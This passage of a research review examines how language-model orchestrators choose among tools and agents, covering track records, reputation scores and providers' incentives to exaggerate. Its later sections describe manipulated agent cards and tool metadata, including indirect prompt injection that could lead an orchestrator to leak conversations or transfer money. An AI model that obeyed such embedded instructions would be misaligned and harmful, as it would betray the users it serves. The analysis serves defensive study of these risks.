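The preference for short names is consistent with IBM's advice to developers. It may also be consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that tool names rarely matter, since they did not test names that differed this much in length.

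Each test compared only one pair of cards for one kind of agent. The 106 requests make it fairly certain that the models preferred one card to the other, but not that they would prefer shorter names or longer descriptions in general.

Qiao and colleagues also do not report changing the order of the cards, so position may have influenced the results. It probably can't explain all of them, because the models preferred the unaltered card in the test of names and the altered one in the test of length. A preference for one position would explain both results only if the cards had changed places between the tests.

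Another problem with comparing positive and negative descriptions is that a negative description is a good reason to avoid an agent. The comparison of similar descriptions is better evidence that tone matters, although those two texts may also have differed in other ways.

### When only one candidate can do the job

Preferences between equivalent tools would matter much more to users if they persisted when one tool was unsuitable. Li and colleagues tested whether they do by adding a CC field to one of two email tools. When the request did not mention a CC, the models chose that tool about half the time and mostly followed the order of the list. When the request asked for a CC, all five models chose the tool with the field in every valid trial, even when it was listed second.

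Other experiments support this result. The two models Wang tested never chose a tool that did not cover the region or language a request needed, and the order of the tools had no effect on GPT-5.4 nano in these cases. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), small open models chose from lists of 15 different tools, only one of which was right for each request. Except for the very smallest, the models trained to follow instructions chose the right tool nearly every time, wherever it was in the list.

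Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, added unsuitable look-alikes to lists of working tools. One type required an input the model could not supply, such as an access key. Six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google called this type in an average of 0.8% of the tasks where it was present, and two small open models did so in about 25% and 29%. The six larger models called look-alikes marked as out of date in 0.9% of tasks, and the small ones did so in 17% and 26%.

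Larger models usually avoid a tool when its listing shows that it cannot do the job. They are less reliable when detecting the problem takes an extra step. Wang asked GPT-5.4 nano to choose a tool for a 300-megabyte file, with one tool limited to 5 megabytes and the other to 2 gigabytes. In half the trials, it chose the 5-megabyte tool. It never chose the tool with the lower limit when the task was to email 120 people and the limits were 3 and 500 recipients. The mix of units in the file sizes may explain the difference, but Wang tested too few tasks to be sure.

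A misleading field name can also lead a model to choose the wrong tool. Li and colleagues repeated the CC test after renaming the more capable tool's recipient field to "recipient_id". Gemini and Qwen still chose this tool in every valid trial, but GPT-5.4 mini, Claude and DeepSeek did so in only 53% to 67%. In the rest, they chose the tool that could not send a copy, which was a real misallocation because the user had asked for one.

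Expectation states theory predicts a similar outcome for a low-status expert, whose proven ability outweighs their status but does not cancel it entirely. In the email test, though, the model could see the relevant ability in the listing. None of these experiments included a tool that accepts every request but often does the work badly, a flaw that a model could not detect from the name, description or input fields.

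## Whether information about past performance improves the choice

A record of past results can expose an agent that accepts every request but often does the work badly. DecisionBench, the delegation experiment that Gao and colleagues published in May 2026, tests whether models use such a record well. It compares the choices models make from bare names, public claims and measured results.

### How DecisionBench works

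The experiment used 11 models from seven vendors, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model served in turn as the orchestrator, with the other ten as its peers. The tasks came from three existing test suites. GAIA contains general questions that require research and tools, τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests long sequences of function calls.

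Gao and colleagues first ran every model on a fifth of the tasks to build its record. A program labelled the steps of each run with one of seven skills and calculated how often the model passed on each skill. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, passed 27 out of 34 times on numerical computation and 12 out of 22 on handling long inputs. In the main test, each of the 11 orchestrators took the other 425 tasks under five conditions, for a total of 23,375 runs.

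In every condition, the orchestrator could send a peer a written subtask and receive an answer. The peer did not see any of the earlier work. The orchestrator knew one of the following about its peers:

- only their names
- profiles that one person compiled from public leaderboards and vendors' model cards, the documents in which vendors describe their models
- summaries by two outside models that had read the peers' earlier runs
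- the measured pass rates, placed in the prompt
- the same pass rates, available only on request through a tool

### How often models chose the peer with the best record

For each delegation, the researchers identified the skill the orchestrator had mostly been using and ranked the peers by their records on that skill. Fidelity at 1 is the share of delegations that went to the top-ranked peer. An orchestrator choosing at random among ten peers would score 10%.

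The third column of the table is calculated from the published percentages.

| Information about peers | Delegations scored | Sent to the peer with the best record | Fidelity at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 339 | 48 | 14.2% |
| Profiles from model cards and leaderboards | 227 | 17 | 7.5% |
| Model-written summaries | 233 | 36 | 15.5% |
| Measured pass rates in the prompt | 250 | 52 | 20.8% |
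| The same pass rates on request | 122 | 36 | 29.5% |

Orchestrators chose slightly better than chance from names alone, so their training text probably contained some information about the other models. Public claims did not help. With curated profiles, orchestrators made 17 correct choices, fewer than the 23 expected from random choice, though the shortfall could be due to chance. Making measured pass rates available on request doubled the share of correct choices compared with names alone.

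Gao and colleagues recommend supplying records through a tool rather than in the prompt. The evidence for this recommendation is weaker than the evidence that records affect choices at all. The gap between 20.8% and 29.5% has a standard error of about 5 points, even if every delegation counts as an independent trial. Models also delegated less when they had to call a tool to get the record, so the two conditions may cover different kinds of subtask.

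Fidelity at 1 favours the measured pass rates because the researchers ranked the peers by the same numbers that the orchestrators saw in two of the conditions. A high score therefore shows that a model followed the record, but not that the chosen peer did the subtask better than another would have. The low score for curated profiles may mean only that public tests rank the models differently. On tool use, for example, the profile of Claude Opus 4.7 cites Anthropic's figure of 77.3% on another test and uses an earlier model's result because no BFCL score had been published for Opus 4.7.

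In all four conditions with profiles, the orchestrator was also instructed to delegate when a peer had a materially higher pass rate on the skill, and not to delegate when the gain was worth less than the cost. The names-only condition did not include this advice, so the advice may account for some of the improvement. It can't account for all of it, because orchestrators with curated profiles had the same advice and the lowest fidelity.

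The figures also leave out most delegations. The published delegation rates imply about 930 delegations with names only and 380 with pass rates on request, roughly three times the number scored. The unscored delegations may have come too early in a task for the program to identify a skill. Of the 832 scored delegations in the conditions with profiles, the program assigned 688 to a single skill, calling tools with correctly formatted inputs. It uses this label for any tool call that is neither a search nor a calculation, so a peer's record on that skill may be of little use in judging whether the peer suits the subtask.

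### Preference for models from the same vendor

Some models favoured peers from their own vendor. Four vendors had two models each in the experiment, so each of those models had one peer from its own vendor among ten and would choose it 10% of the time by chance. GPT-5.5 chose OpenAI's other model in about 19 of 52 delegations, 3.7 times the chance rate. The ratio was 1.9 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 1.5 for both Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

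Anthropic's models did not show this preference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose Google's other model less often than expected by chance. The result for DeepSeek V4 Pro was 5 delegations out of 27, compared with about 3 expected by chance.

Choosing a peer from the same vendor is not necessarily a mistake. Unlike the identical tools in other experiments, these peers differed in ability, and GPT-5.4 may have been a good choice for some of GPT-5.5's subtasks. Comparing each same-vendor choice with the peers' records would help show whether it reflected a preference for the vendor or the peer's ability. Differences in ability may also explain why models from other vendors sent a disproportionate share of their work to Anthropic and Google models.

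### Why the quality of the work hardly changed

Choosing better peers did not improve results overall. The next table gives the success rate on each suite with names only, the range of changes across the four conditions with profiles, and the estimated gain from ideal delegation. The last column repeats that estimate assuming peers perform at only 70% of their recorded level.

| Suite | Success, names only | Change with profiles (points) | Delegations per task | Estimated gain from ideal delegation | Gain if peers do 70% as well |
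|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 40.7% | −1.4 to +0.1 | 0.19 to 0.41 | 26.9 points | 15.2 points |
| τ-bench | 69.5% | −2.3 to +0.1 | 0.02 or fewer | 15.3 points | 6.4 points |
| BFCL | 53.6% | −0.8 to +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.17 | 31.3 points | 19.0 points |

The best-supported explanation is that delegation was rare. Models that could request pass rates had double the fidelity but delegated much less, so the number of scored delegations to the best peer fell from 48 to 36. If the 15-point rise in fidelity applied to all of the roughly 380 delegations in that condition, about 58 more of them would have gone to the best peer than at the names-only rate. Even if each of these had turned a failure into a success, the average over 4,675 runs would have risen by only 1.2 points. The 95% confidence interval for the actual change runs from −1.4 to +1.7 points, so the experiment could easily have missed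 an improvement of that size.

Gemini 3 Flash, which delegated often, fits this explanation. When it could request pass rates, its fidelity on GAIA rose from 11% to 33% and its success from 40.6% to 57.1%. Both rose less when the prompt included the rates. The improvement with requested rates was the largest for any model on any suite, but the researchers ran each combination only once, so part of it is probably luck. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse on GAIA with every kind of profile, by 4.5 to 6.8 points.

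Delegating less also saved time. On GAIA, the average task took 79 seconds when the orchestrator could request pass rates and 105 seconds when it had only names. The success rate was the same, and the cost was slightly lower with pass rates on request. The advice against unprofitable delegation may have contributed more to these savings than the pass rates did.

Some skill records cover few tasks. Claude Opus 4.7's record on its best skill, following a company's policies, is 9 passes out of 11 tasks, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 52% to 95%. If one peer truly succeeds on 80% of tasks and another on 70%, and each has a record of 11 tasks, the weaker peer will have the better record 21% of the time and the two will tie 17% of the time. With 52 tasks each, the number in Claude Opus 4.7's record on tool calls, the weaker peer would still have the better record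 about 10% of the time. With ten peers, a lucky record is more likely to rank first.

Reading the runs instead of counting passes still left uncertainty. The two models that wrote the summaries often ranked a peer's skills differently, and their rankings had an average correlation of 0.54.

**A wrong choice may do little harm.** If several peers can do a subtask, picking the third best does no harm. The results by skill are consistent with this but are weak evidence for it. Profiles made almost no difference on the 1,384 tasks that mainly involved tool calls. On the 85 tasks that mainly involved reasoning in several steps, success rose by 5.9 percentage points, or about five tasks, when the orchestrator could request pass rates. DecisionBench cannot settle this because it did not run the subtasks on the peers that were not chosen.

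**The estimated gain is optimistic.** The calculation takes the best peer's record at face value, but a peer that ranks first partly through luck will usually do worse next time. The calculation also assumes that no context is lost when a task is delegated. It underestimates the gain in one respect, because it allows only one delegation per task. GAIA tasks have three to seven steps, and an orchestrator that chose the best peer for each step could do better.

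Much of the estimated gain comes from replacing a weak model rather than from dividing up work well. On GAIA, MiniMax M2.5 rises from 17% to an estimated 80%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash rises from 27% to the same 80%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 93% as an orchestrator. A user with a weak orchestrator would therefore gain more on GAIA by switching to Gemini 3.1 Pro than by perfecting the weak model's delegation.

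### Records when the orchestrator has to delegate

If rare delegation explains the flat results, records should matter more to an orchestrator that cannot do the work itself. In SwarmBench, from a different group, Gao and colleagues barred the main model from using tools or answering alone, so it had to choose a model from a pool of six for every helper it created. Their best set-up gave GPT-5.4 three kinds of lessons from earlier runs: workflows, practical tips, and profiles of how each model in the pool had performed.

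Removing any one kind of lesson lowered scores. Without the performance profiles, scores fell on all four tasks tested, by an average of 2.5 points out of 100. They fell by 1.8 points without the tips and by 1.2 without the workflows. The profiles mattered most for diagnosing software failures, where the score fell from 16.4 to 12.6 without them.

This supports the idea that a record of past performance helps when the choice of agent matters, but each task had only 50 examples. The researchers also appear to have drawn the lessons from runs on the benchmark's own tasks. If they used the same examples for learning and testing, the profiles would look more useful than they would be on new work.

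The researchers also tested whether lessons from one task help on another, this time with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the orchestrator. On a web-search task, it scored 19.1 without lessons and 23.6 with lessons from the same task. It scored 11.4 with lessons from a document-reading task and 15.1 with lessons from a writing task, both worse than with no lessons. On the writing task, lessons from any source helped at least slightly. The lessons combined workflows and tips with model profiles, so misleading profiles may not have caused the losses on the web-search task.

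### Asking agents to check what they know

An agent without a track record can still check whether it has the information a request calls for. Trombino and colleagues proposed this check for cases like the broken door badge and tested it on seven agents for company departments such as legal, sales and accounting. Each agent had its own policy documents. Each of the 140 questions had exactly one agent that could answer it, so random choice would be right 14% of the time.

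The orchestrator rated each agent from its description and asked for document checks only if no rating was high enough.

| Agents' descriptions | Correct agent, descriptions alone | Correct agent, with document checks |
|---|---|---|
| Short and generic (about 120 characters) | 43.6% | 87.1% |
| Long, written from the agent's documents (about 1,000 characters) | 68.6% | 95.0% |

The checks improved accuracy more than better descriptions did. They also made the whole test take five to six times as long. A memory of earlier routing decisions could reduce this time for repeated questions, but the researchers did not include one in the test.

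A document check is still a self-report, and it measures whether an agent has relevant material rather than whether it answers well. The test also suited the method, because every question had one correct agent with the answer in its files. Trombino and colleagues assume that agents cooperate, and they acknowledge that a badly configured or dishonest agent could misreport what it can do. For example, an agent that always says yes would remain a candidate for every uncertain request.

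### Win rates from users' comparisons

Users can supply a judgement that does not come from the agent. Gu (2026), in *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents*, builds profiles from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. Gu sorted the prompts into 30 task types by similarity of meaning and calculated a separate win rate for each model on each type:

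$$w_{m,c} = \frac{\text{comparisons on task type } c \text{ won by model } m}{\text{all comparisons on task type } c \text{ involving model } m}$$

The proposed system classifies a new request by type, lets the user correct the classification, and delegates to the model with the highest win rate. If comparisons for that type of task often end in a tie, the system asks a clarifying question or has a second model check the work. A high tie rate does not necessarily indicate a problem, though, because voters may also call a tie when both answers are good.

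Gu found that knowing the task type improved predictions of which model would win a comparison. That supports keeping separate records for different kinds of work. However, the predictions also drew on the two answers being compared, which an orchestrator does not have when it delegates. The finding also does not show that delegating by win rate leads to better work.

A win rate measures what people prefer in a single reply. An agent that books flights has to complete a series of actions, and a user comparing two replies cannot see whether a seat was reserved. A simple win rate also ignores the strength of the opponents, so a model that wins 60% of its comparisons against weak rivals will rank above one that wins 55% against strong ones.

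### Reputation scores

Reputation systems update a score after each job. In Kumal, Liu and Xu (2026), in *DART*, the score depends on whether the agent succeeded, the quality of its output, how well its skills matched the task and whether it finished on time. The system combines the score with other information as

$$\text{suitability} = \lambda_1 M + \lambda_2 \rho M - \lambda_3 L$$

where *M* is the match between the agent's skills and the task, *ρ* is its reputation and *L* is its current workload, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights λ add up to 1. The system then picks an agent at random, with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its suitability.

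New agents start with a reputation of 0.50, while established agents in the experiment reached about 0.80. Suppose one agent of each kind is free, both match the task perfectly and the three weights are equal. The new agent's suitability is then 0.50 and the established agent's is 0.60, so the new agent gets about 47.5% of the work and the established one 52.5%. This rule gives new agents many chances to build a record, but a good record has very little influence on the choice.

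That may be why reputation made so little difference. In five simulated runs of 150 tasks with 19 agents, matching by skill alone succeeded on 89.1% of tasks. Adding reputation raised this to 90.4%, a gain of two tasks per run, which is less than the standard deviation between runs of about three tasks. The complete system, which also balanced workloads, used incentives and monitored for anomalies, reached 93.3%.

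Each agent has a single reputation score for all kinds of work, so a score earned by querying databases also counts when the task is planning a journey. Only the skill match, which relies on a profile of the agent's abilities, reduces the risk of choosing an agent unsuited to the task.

A record also goes out of date when an agent's behaviour changes. Kumal and colleagues simulated three agents that worked honestly at first and then began to return corrupted results. The system, which judged agents by their last five tasks, took 2 rounds to remove the agent that corrupted all its work, 11 to remove the one that corrupted 70%, and 20 to remove the one that corrupted 60%. A longer record is less sensitive to luck but slower to show that an agent has got worse. In a separate simulation, judging agents by their last 20 tasks instead of their last 3 raised the average delay from 6 rounds to 48.

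### Orchestrators trained on outcomes

Developers can also train an orchestrator on the results of its own choices instead of giving it a record to read. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) did this in *E3-ORCH* with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The orchestrator sets an intermediate goal, divides it into subtasks and assigns each one to another model, called an executor. It sees the executors only as anonymous profiles listing their abilities, costs and tools, which removes brand names that might lead it to favor a particular vendor.

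A job can fail because of a bad choice of executor, a bad plan or bad luck, which makes it hard to know what to learn from the result. Liu and colleagues therefore returned to the same point in a job, tried a different decision and let the work continue from there. A decision with *k* successes in *n* continuations earns the reward

$$R = P(\psi > \psi_0), \qquad \psi \sim \text{Beta}(k+1,\; n-k+1), \quad \psi_0 \sim \text{Beta}(1,\; n+1)$$

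Here *ψ* is the decision's unknown success rate given its results, and *ψ*₀ is the rate for a decision that failed every time in the same number of attempts. The reward is 0.83 for one success in one attempt and 0.996 for four in four, so the same 100% success rate gets a lower reward when it is based on fewer attempts. Replacing this reward with the plain success rate lowered average performance by 1.7 to 3.3 points, depending on the kind of task.

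The trained orchestrator beat the best competing method on each of the seven benchmarks, by 0.7 to 3.8 points. Some of the competing methods had also learned from outcomes. The gains reflect better planning as well as better choices of executor, so they don't measure the value of the choices alone.

During training, the orchestrator learned to choose between a cheap, weak executor and an expensive, strong one according to the type of task. The cheap executor's share of calls rose from 59% to 75% on a mathematics benchmark but fell from 55% to 32% on one that simulates household tasks.

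New executors are a harder test for an orchestrator trained on old ones. Liu and colleagues' orchestrator performed better when they added a third executor without further training, and also when they added more detail to the profiles. MasRouter, a competing trained router, lost 7.8 to 9.0 points under the two changes. The new orchestrator could use an unfamiliar executor because it could read the executor's profile, which the researchers supplied. For an outside agent with no history, the provider may be the only one able to write that profile.

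## How self-descriptions can be used to win selection

The provider of a new flight agent earns money when orchestrators choose the agent, so it has good reason to write a flattering profile. If orchestrators respond to wording, the provider can win work by rewriting the profile without changing the agent.

### Why providers gain from stronger claims

Rewriting a description takes minutes, while making an agent more reliable can take months. A stronger claim pays whenever

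$$(s_1 - s_0)\,N v > c + pL$$

where *s*₀ and *s*₁ are the agent's share of the requests before and after the change, *N* is the number of requests and *v* is the profit on each. On the other side, *c* is the cost of writing the new text, *p* is the chance that someone catches a misleading claim, and *L* is what the provider then loses.

Suppose an agent competes with one equally good rival for 10,000 bookings a month and makes 10 cents on each one it wins. If a stronger description raises its share from 50% to 70%, it gains $200 a month for very little work. If exposure would cost the provider $5,000, the change would be unprofitable only if the chance of exposure that month were above 4%.

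An agent that uses its description to win selection probably has little chance of being caught when its rival is also good. A user booking a seat gets one either way and has nothing to complain about, while the rival may never learn that an orchestrator considered it. Outright deception is also easy to attempt. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues point out that registering a web domain costs little and that the A2A standard publicly specifies where to publish an agent card.

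Once one provider adds praise, its competitors have a reason to do the same. Wang describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, where each party does best by making a choice that leaves them all worse off if everyone makes it. In Wang's experiments, praise multiplied the odds that GPT-5.4 nano would choose a tool by about 23. The table shows the share of work this implies for a provider when two equal tools compete.

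| | Rival's description is plain | Rival's description has praise |
|---|---|---|
| Own description is plain | 50% | 4% |
| Own description has praise | 96% | 50% |

Adding praise gains the provider 46 percentage points whatever the rival does. If praise multiplies the odds by *κ*, the gain as a fraction of an equal share is

$$\frac{\kappa - 1}{\kappa + 1}$$

This is 0.92 for GPT-5.4 nano and 0.82 for GPT-5.4 mini, where *κ* is about 10. Adding praise is therefore worthwhile unless it costs nearly as much as an equal share of the work would earn.

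When both providers add praise, each is again selected 50% of the time, so neither gains from the effort of writing it, though that effort is small. Users may lose more, because praise that appears in every description can't help an orchestrator choose. Wang compares this to the markets the economist George Akerlof described in 1970, in which buyers cannot judge quality, and warns that unverifiable descriptions could make a whole registry uninformative.

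The calculation assumes that praise helps a tool as much when its rival is also praised as when it isn't, but Wang estimated the multiplier from trials in which only one of the two tools was praised. The multiplier for GPT-5.4 nano also varied with list position, from about 5 for a tool listed first to about 130 for one listed second.

### When cheap claims can still inform

Economists call communication "cheap talk" when it costs the speaker nothing and the listener cannot verify it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a well-informed sender whose message influences a receiver's action, which affects them both. They showed that when the two want somewhat different things, the sender reports only a range in which the truth lies.

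In a simple version of the model, an orchestrator estimates an agent's success rate, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The orchestrator's goal is an accurate estimate, while the provider wants one that is 10 percentage points too high. An exact figure from the provider isn't reliable, because a provider whose agent succeeds 60% of the time would claim 70%.

The orchestrator can trust a vaguer claim. Suppose providers may only claim to be above or below 30%, and the orchestrator takes the middle of the range, 65% or 15%, as its estimate. A provider at 20% would like an estimate of 30%. It is better off truthfully claiming the lower range, because 15% is closer to 30% than 65% is. A provider at 40% would like an estimate of 50%, so it is also better off telling the truth and claiming the higher range.

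With *b* as the gap between what the two parties want, the largest number of ranges that providers will report honestly is the largest whole number *N* for which

$$2N(N-1)\,b < 1$$

| Provider wants the estimate too high by | Ranges the orchestrator can distinguish |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 7 |
| 5 points | 3 |
| 10 points | 2 |
| 25 points or more | 1 (the claim has no value) |

A provider that earns a fee for every attempted booking wants the orchestrator to rate its agent as highly as possible, however bad the agent is. All such providers would make the same claim, so a sensible orchestrator would ignore it. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the two extremes. If sender and receiver want the same thing, the sender can reveal everything and be believed. If their interests are directly opposed, cheap talk gives the receiver no useful information.

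Descriptions can therefore be informative when the provider also loses from a bad choice. This is normally true inside a single company. It may also be true in an open market if an agent earns money only for completed bookings and loses something on each failed attempt, because its provider then gains nothing by advertising train tickets the agent cannot sell.

Some claims are also riskier to make than others. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and verifiable disclosure, in which a speaker can withhold information but not lie, at the other. An agent that falsely claims to book flights may fail the first time it tries, so its claim falls between the two. A claim to be excellent is close to pure cheap talk because nobody can disprove it.

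Human status is usually harder to fake than an agent's title. An agent's provider can give it any title, but a sergeant becomes a captain only if the Air Force awards him the rank, which takes years. Titles on agent cards may therefore be a worse guide to ability than rank is among people, even though people also rely on rank for tasks where it is irrelevant.

The theory assumes that the listener knows what the speaker wants and discounts the message accordingly. Language models could do this, since an agent card obviously comes from an interested party, but experiments with edited descriptions show that they often don't.

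### Edited descriptions of identical tools

The best-known experiment is in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the published version of their study of identical tools. They took test cases from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard that each contain one request and one suitable tool, and added a second tool that differed only in its description. They placed the second tool before the original in one run and after it in another.

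A tool counted as correctly used if the model called it at least once and never gave it wrong arguments. The table compares the correct usage of edited and original tools, averaged over both orders.

| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Several kinds of edit combined | More than 11 to 1 | More than 11 to 1 |
| Claims of superiority or priority | More than 7 to 1 | More than 7 to 1 |
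| Famous names or numbers of users | At most about 1.4 to 1 | Almost no effect |

None of these edits changed what the tool could do. The claims with the largest effect were among the hardest to check, while a user count could at least be verified. Faghih and colleagues found that claims of active maintenance also strongly increased a tool's use. They also tested usage examples, changes in length and tone, and descriptions in more than one language.

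The edits must have overcome much of GPT-4.1's preference for the first tool in the list, which it used in about 80% of cases when the descriptions were identical. If its total use of the two tools stayed the same, a ratio of 7 to 1 means it used the original tool in less than a quarter of cases when that tool came first.

The published version compares the strongest edits on 17 open and proprietary models of various sizes and training methods, up from 10 models in an earlier version. Combined edits and claims of superiority were the most effective overall, and claims of maintenance worked especially well on proprietary models. Larger models and those trained to reason before answering were still vulnerable.

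When the edits competed with one another, claims of superiority did best against weaker edits but lost narrowly to the combined edit. A provider could therefore lose its advantage when a rival copies or outdoes its description, which fits the prisoner's dilemma.

### Praise on newer models

Before testing praise on GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini, Wang checked whether two of the edits from Faghih and colleagues still worked. Both edits clearly made both models choose the edited tool more often. This directly replicates the earlier finding on models from 2026, although both models are small.

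The main experiment separated the effect of praise from that of other changes. Each request came with two tools with the same function, and neutral filler kept their descriptions about equally long. Wang used a script to confirm that the praise contained no numbers, units or words about capability. GPT-5.4 nano made 12,760 choices across 11 kinds of task, and GPT-5.4 mini made 3,480 across three. The table shows how many percentage points each addition added to a tool's share of the choices.

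| Addition to the description | GPT-5.4 nano | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Superlatives | +31 | +39 |
| Claims of popularity | +18 | +16 |
| Endorsement by experts | +7 | +24 |
| Promises of good results | +6 | +4 |
| All four kinds of praise | +44 | +43 |
| A verifiable specification | +28 | +40 |

A checkable specification did no better than a superlative. A careful buyer would give more weight to the specification, because a false one is easier to expose. Superlatives also had more influence than expert endorsements, although endorsements are the claims here that most resemble the status cues that affect people.

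Combining all four kinds of praise raised a tool's share from about 53% to 96% with GPT-5.4 nano and from 47% to 90% with GPT-5.4 mini. The higher shares are ratios of about 24 to 1 and 9 to 1, comparable to the 11 to 1 that Faghih and colleagues found for combined edits.

Wang had set aside three kinds of task until the analysis was fixed. On these, combined praise still raised a tool's share by 35 percentage points with nano and by 31 with mini, which was tested on only two of the three. No single kind of praise had a statistically significant effect, but the test could have missed effects smaller than 16 to 26 points. Independent raters had not yet confirmed that all the phrases were free of checkable claims.

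Praise could also outweigh list order. GPT-5.4 nano chose a praised tool listed second 98% of the time, and a plain tool listed first 76% of the time. For GPT-5.4 mini, praise and first place had about the same effect.

Earlier exploratory trials covered more models but used longer sales text that also contained words about capability. DeepSeek-V3 picked the tool with the sales text in 95% of trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked it in 68%, and three OpenAI models fell in between. With five tools to choose from, DeepSeek-V3 and two of the OpenAI models picked that tool every time, while Claude picked it 47% of the time. Claude did not respond to any single kind of praise.

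The difference between Claude and the others suggests that susceptibility depends on how developers train a model, and that newer models could be less susceptible. However, for the exploratory trials Wang picked tasks that had shown large effects in earlier runs, so the percentages probably overstate how well sales text works in general. None of these experiments included the leading models of late 2026.

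Providers that already exaggerate may gain little by also inventing evidence. In another exploratory test, adding invented statistics and endorsements to a description that already contained praise lowered its share of choices by 2 points. GPT-5.4 mini chose the tool with the invented claims 84% of the time, down from 96% with praise alone. However, praise alone had left little room for improvement.

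### When praise sends work to the wrong tool

The loss to users is clearer when one tool cannot do the job. Wang gave models pairs of tools in which one tool's limit was too low for the request, and added praise to that tool's description. Each description stated its tool's limit. The last two columns show how often GPT-5.4 nano chose the inadequate tool.

| Request | Limit of each tool | Without praise | With praise |
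|---|---|---|---|
| Handle a 300 MB file | 5 MB or 2 GB | 50% | 80% |
| Find 15 sources | 5 or 20 results | 8% | 68% |
| Run code for 5 minutes | 10 seconds or 30 minutes | 8% | 50% |
| Invite 40 people to a meeting | 5 or 100 attendees | 5% | 35% |
| Email 120 people | 3 or 500 recipients | 0% | 20% |
| Analyse 250,000 rows of data | 1,000 or 10 million rows | 3% | 13% |

The model had the information to avoid these misallocations. Praise caused the most errors when comparing the limits took an extra step, such as converting units, or when the shortfall was small. GPT-5.4 mini was more reliable. On the four tasks of this kind that it attempted, it chose the inadequate tool only for the web search, where it did so in 43% of trials with praise and none without.

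Neither model chose a tool that did not cover the right region or language, even when the tool was praised. Praise moved choices by at most 3 points towards a tool that asked for unnecessary access to data, though the request stated that no personal data was needed. In Li and colleagues' study, all five models likewise chose the only tool that met an explicit requirement.

In the exploratory trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose a promoted tool with the wrong coverage 18% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3 and two OpenAI models never did. When the promoted tool returned 5 search results and its rival returned 10, Claude chose the promoted tool in 28% of trials, and the other three models chose it in 75% to 100%. Choosing the tool with fewer results is a milder error, because that tool can still partly answer the request.

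Wang's experiments show that wording can outweigh a visible difference in ability. They do not measure the effect of wording when the listing omits the difference, such as when one flight agent succeeds on 90% of bookings and another on 50%. In that case, a model would have less information to set against the praise, unless it also had the agents' records.

### Why promotional words had little effect in real listings

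Blankenstein and colleagues counted the promotional words that providers of 50 real services had already written, and found no consistent relationship between those words and selection. This does not contradict the experiments by Faghih and colleagues and by Wang, who inserted claims themselves. Blankenstein and colleagues contrast their work on small, ordinary differences with studies of deliberate manipulation.

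Ordinary listings may not differ enough in their wording to show an effect. A simple word count also doesn't distinguish mild praise from a claim to be better than every rival. Other researchers had collected the listings from RapidAPI by 2024, so the providers were probably writing for human developers.

Other differences between the services could also hide an effect. If weaker services use more praise, for example, the praise might win them choices they would otherwise lose, and the effects of praise and weakness would roughly cancel. With only 50 services, a correlation weaker than about 0.28 would not be statistically significant. The finding suggests that promotional wording did not explain much of the bias in that marketplace, but it doesn't show what would happen if providers started writing their descriptions to appeal to models.

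### Exaggeration, false skills and embedded instructions

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues divide manipulated agent cards into ten kinds, including exaggerated claims, false skills and instructions aimed at the model. These three exploit different weaknesses in the orchestrator.

**Exaggeration** works because models give weight to uninformative text. A flight agent with a boastful description may be good at booking flights. Comparing the description with the agent's code would often reveal nothing, because praise contains no specific claim to check. A better model could solve this by ignoring the praise.

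**False claims of skill** work because the orchestrator lacks evidence to check them against. If a card falsely says that an agent can issue refunds, an orchestrator that sends it a cancellation has reasoned correctly from false information. A more capable model could easily make the same mistake. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also include cards that list skills unrelated to the agent's stated purpose, and cards whose skills look harmless separately but together allow more than the user intended.

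**Embedded instructions** can work because the card's text enters the same context window as the employee's request, so the model may follow a sentence in the description as if the user or developer had written it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It can succeed even without evidence that the agent is good.

Instructions in an agent's card can do more harm than causing a poor choice of agent. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues warn that they could lead an orchestrator to reveal the conversation to an attacker or transfer money. An attacker could avoid having to build a reputation by breaking into a trusted provider's website and replacing the card there.

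The boundary between these categories is not always clear. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues found a public card that combined ordinary marketing with a sentence about which agent to recommend, and classified it as ranking manipulation. A provider that follows IBM's advice to treat its description as instructions to the model may also come close to manipulation without meaning to deceive anyone.

### Optimised metadata and poisoned cards

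Security researchers have optimised tool listings to win selection. Wang summarises several of these studies. Sneh and colleagues (2025) got one tool selected more often by changing its name and description. Mo and colleagues (2025) made models prefer malicious tools by using attractive metadata that broke no formatting rules. Jiawen Shi and colleagues (2026) influenced selection by adding an optimised malicious document to a library of tools.

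The threat in this research is more serious than ordinary advertising. A promoted weather service still returns a forecast, but a malicious tool may take the user's data once the model calls it. Attackers also have less reason to worry about *L*, the loss from being exposed, because they can abandon one listing and publish another.

The evidence on agent cards is more limited. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues cite an experiment by Deshmukh and colleagues in which manipulated cards redirected orchestrators to addresses controlled by an attacker. They also describe A2ASecBench, which tests the security of A2A systems against six kinds of attack. Two involve agent cards, one using a false identity and the other misrepresenting what the agent can do.

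Qiao and colleagues also used the duplicate flight-booking cards they gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro to simulate an attack. The altered copy stood for a malicious agent with its own network address, and the researchers checked whether the model returned that address. Repeating the description led the models to choose the altered copy most of the time, but lengthening its name made them less likely to choose it. An attacker therefore can't assume that a change that works in one field will work in another.

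## Screening descriptions and reducing their influence

Developers can protect an orchestrator from misleading descriptions by screening them out or by giving all descriptions less influence over the choice of agent. How much effort this deserves depends partly on how common manipulation is outside the laboratory.

### Manipulation in public listings

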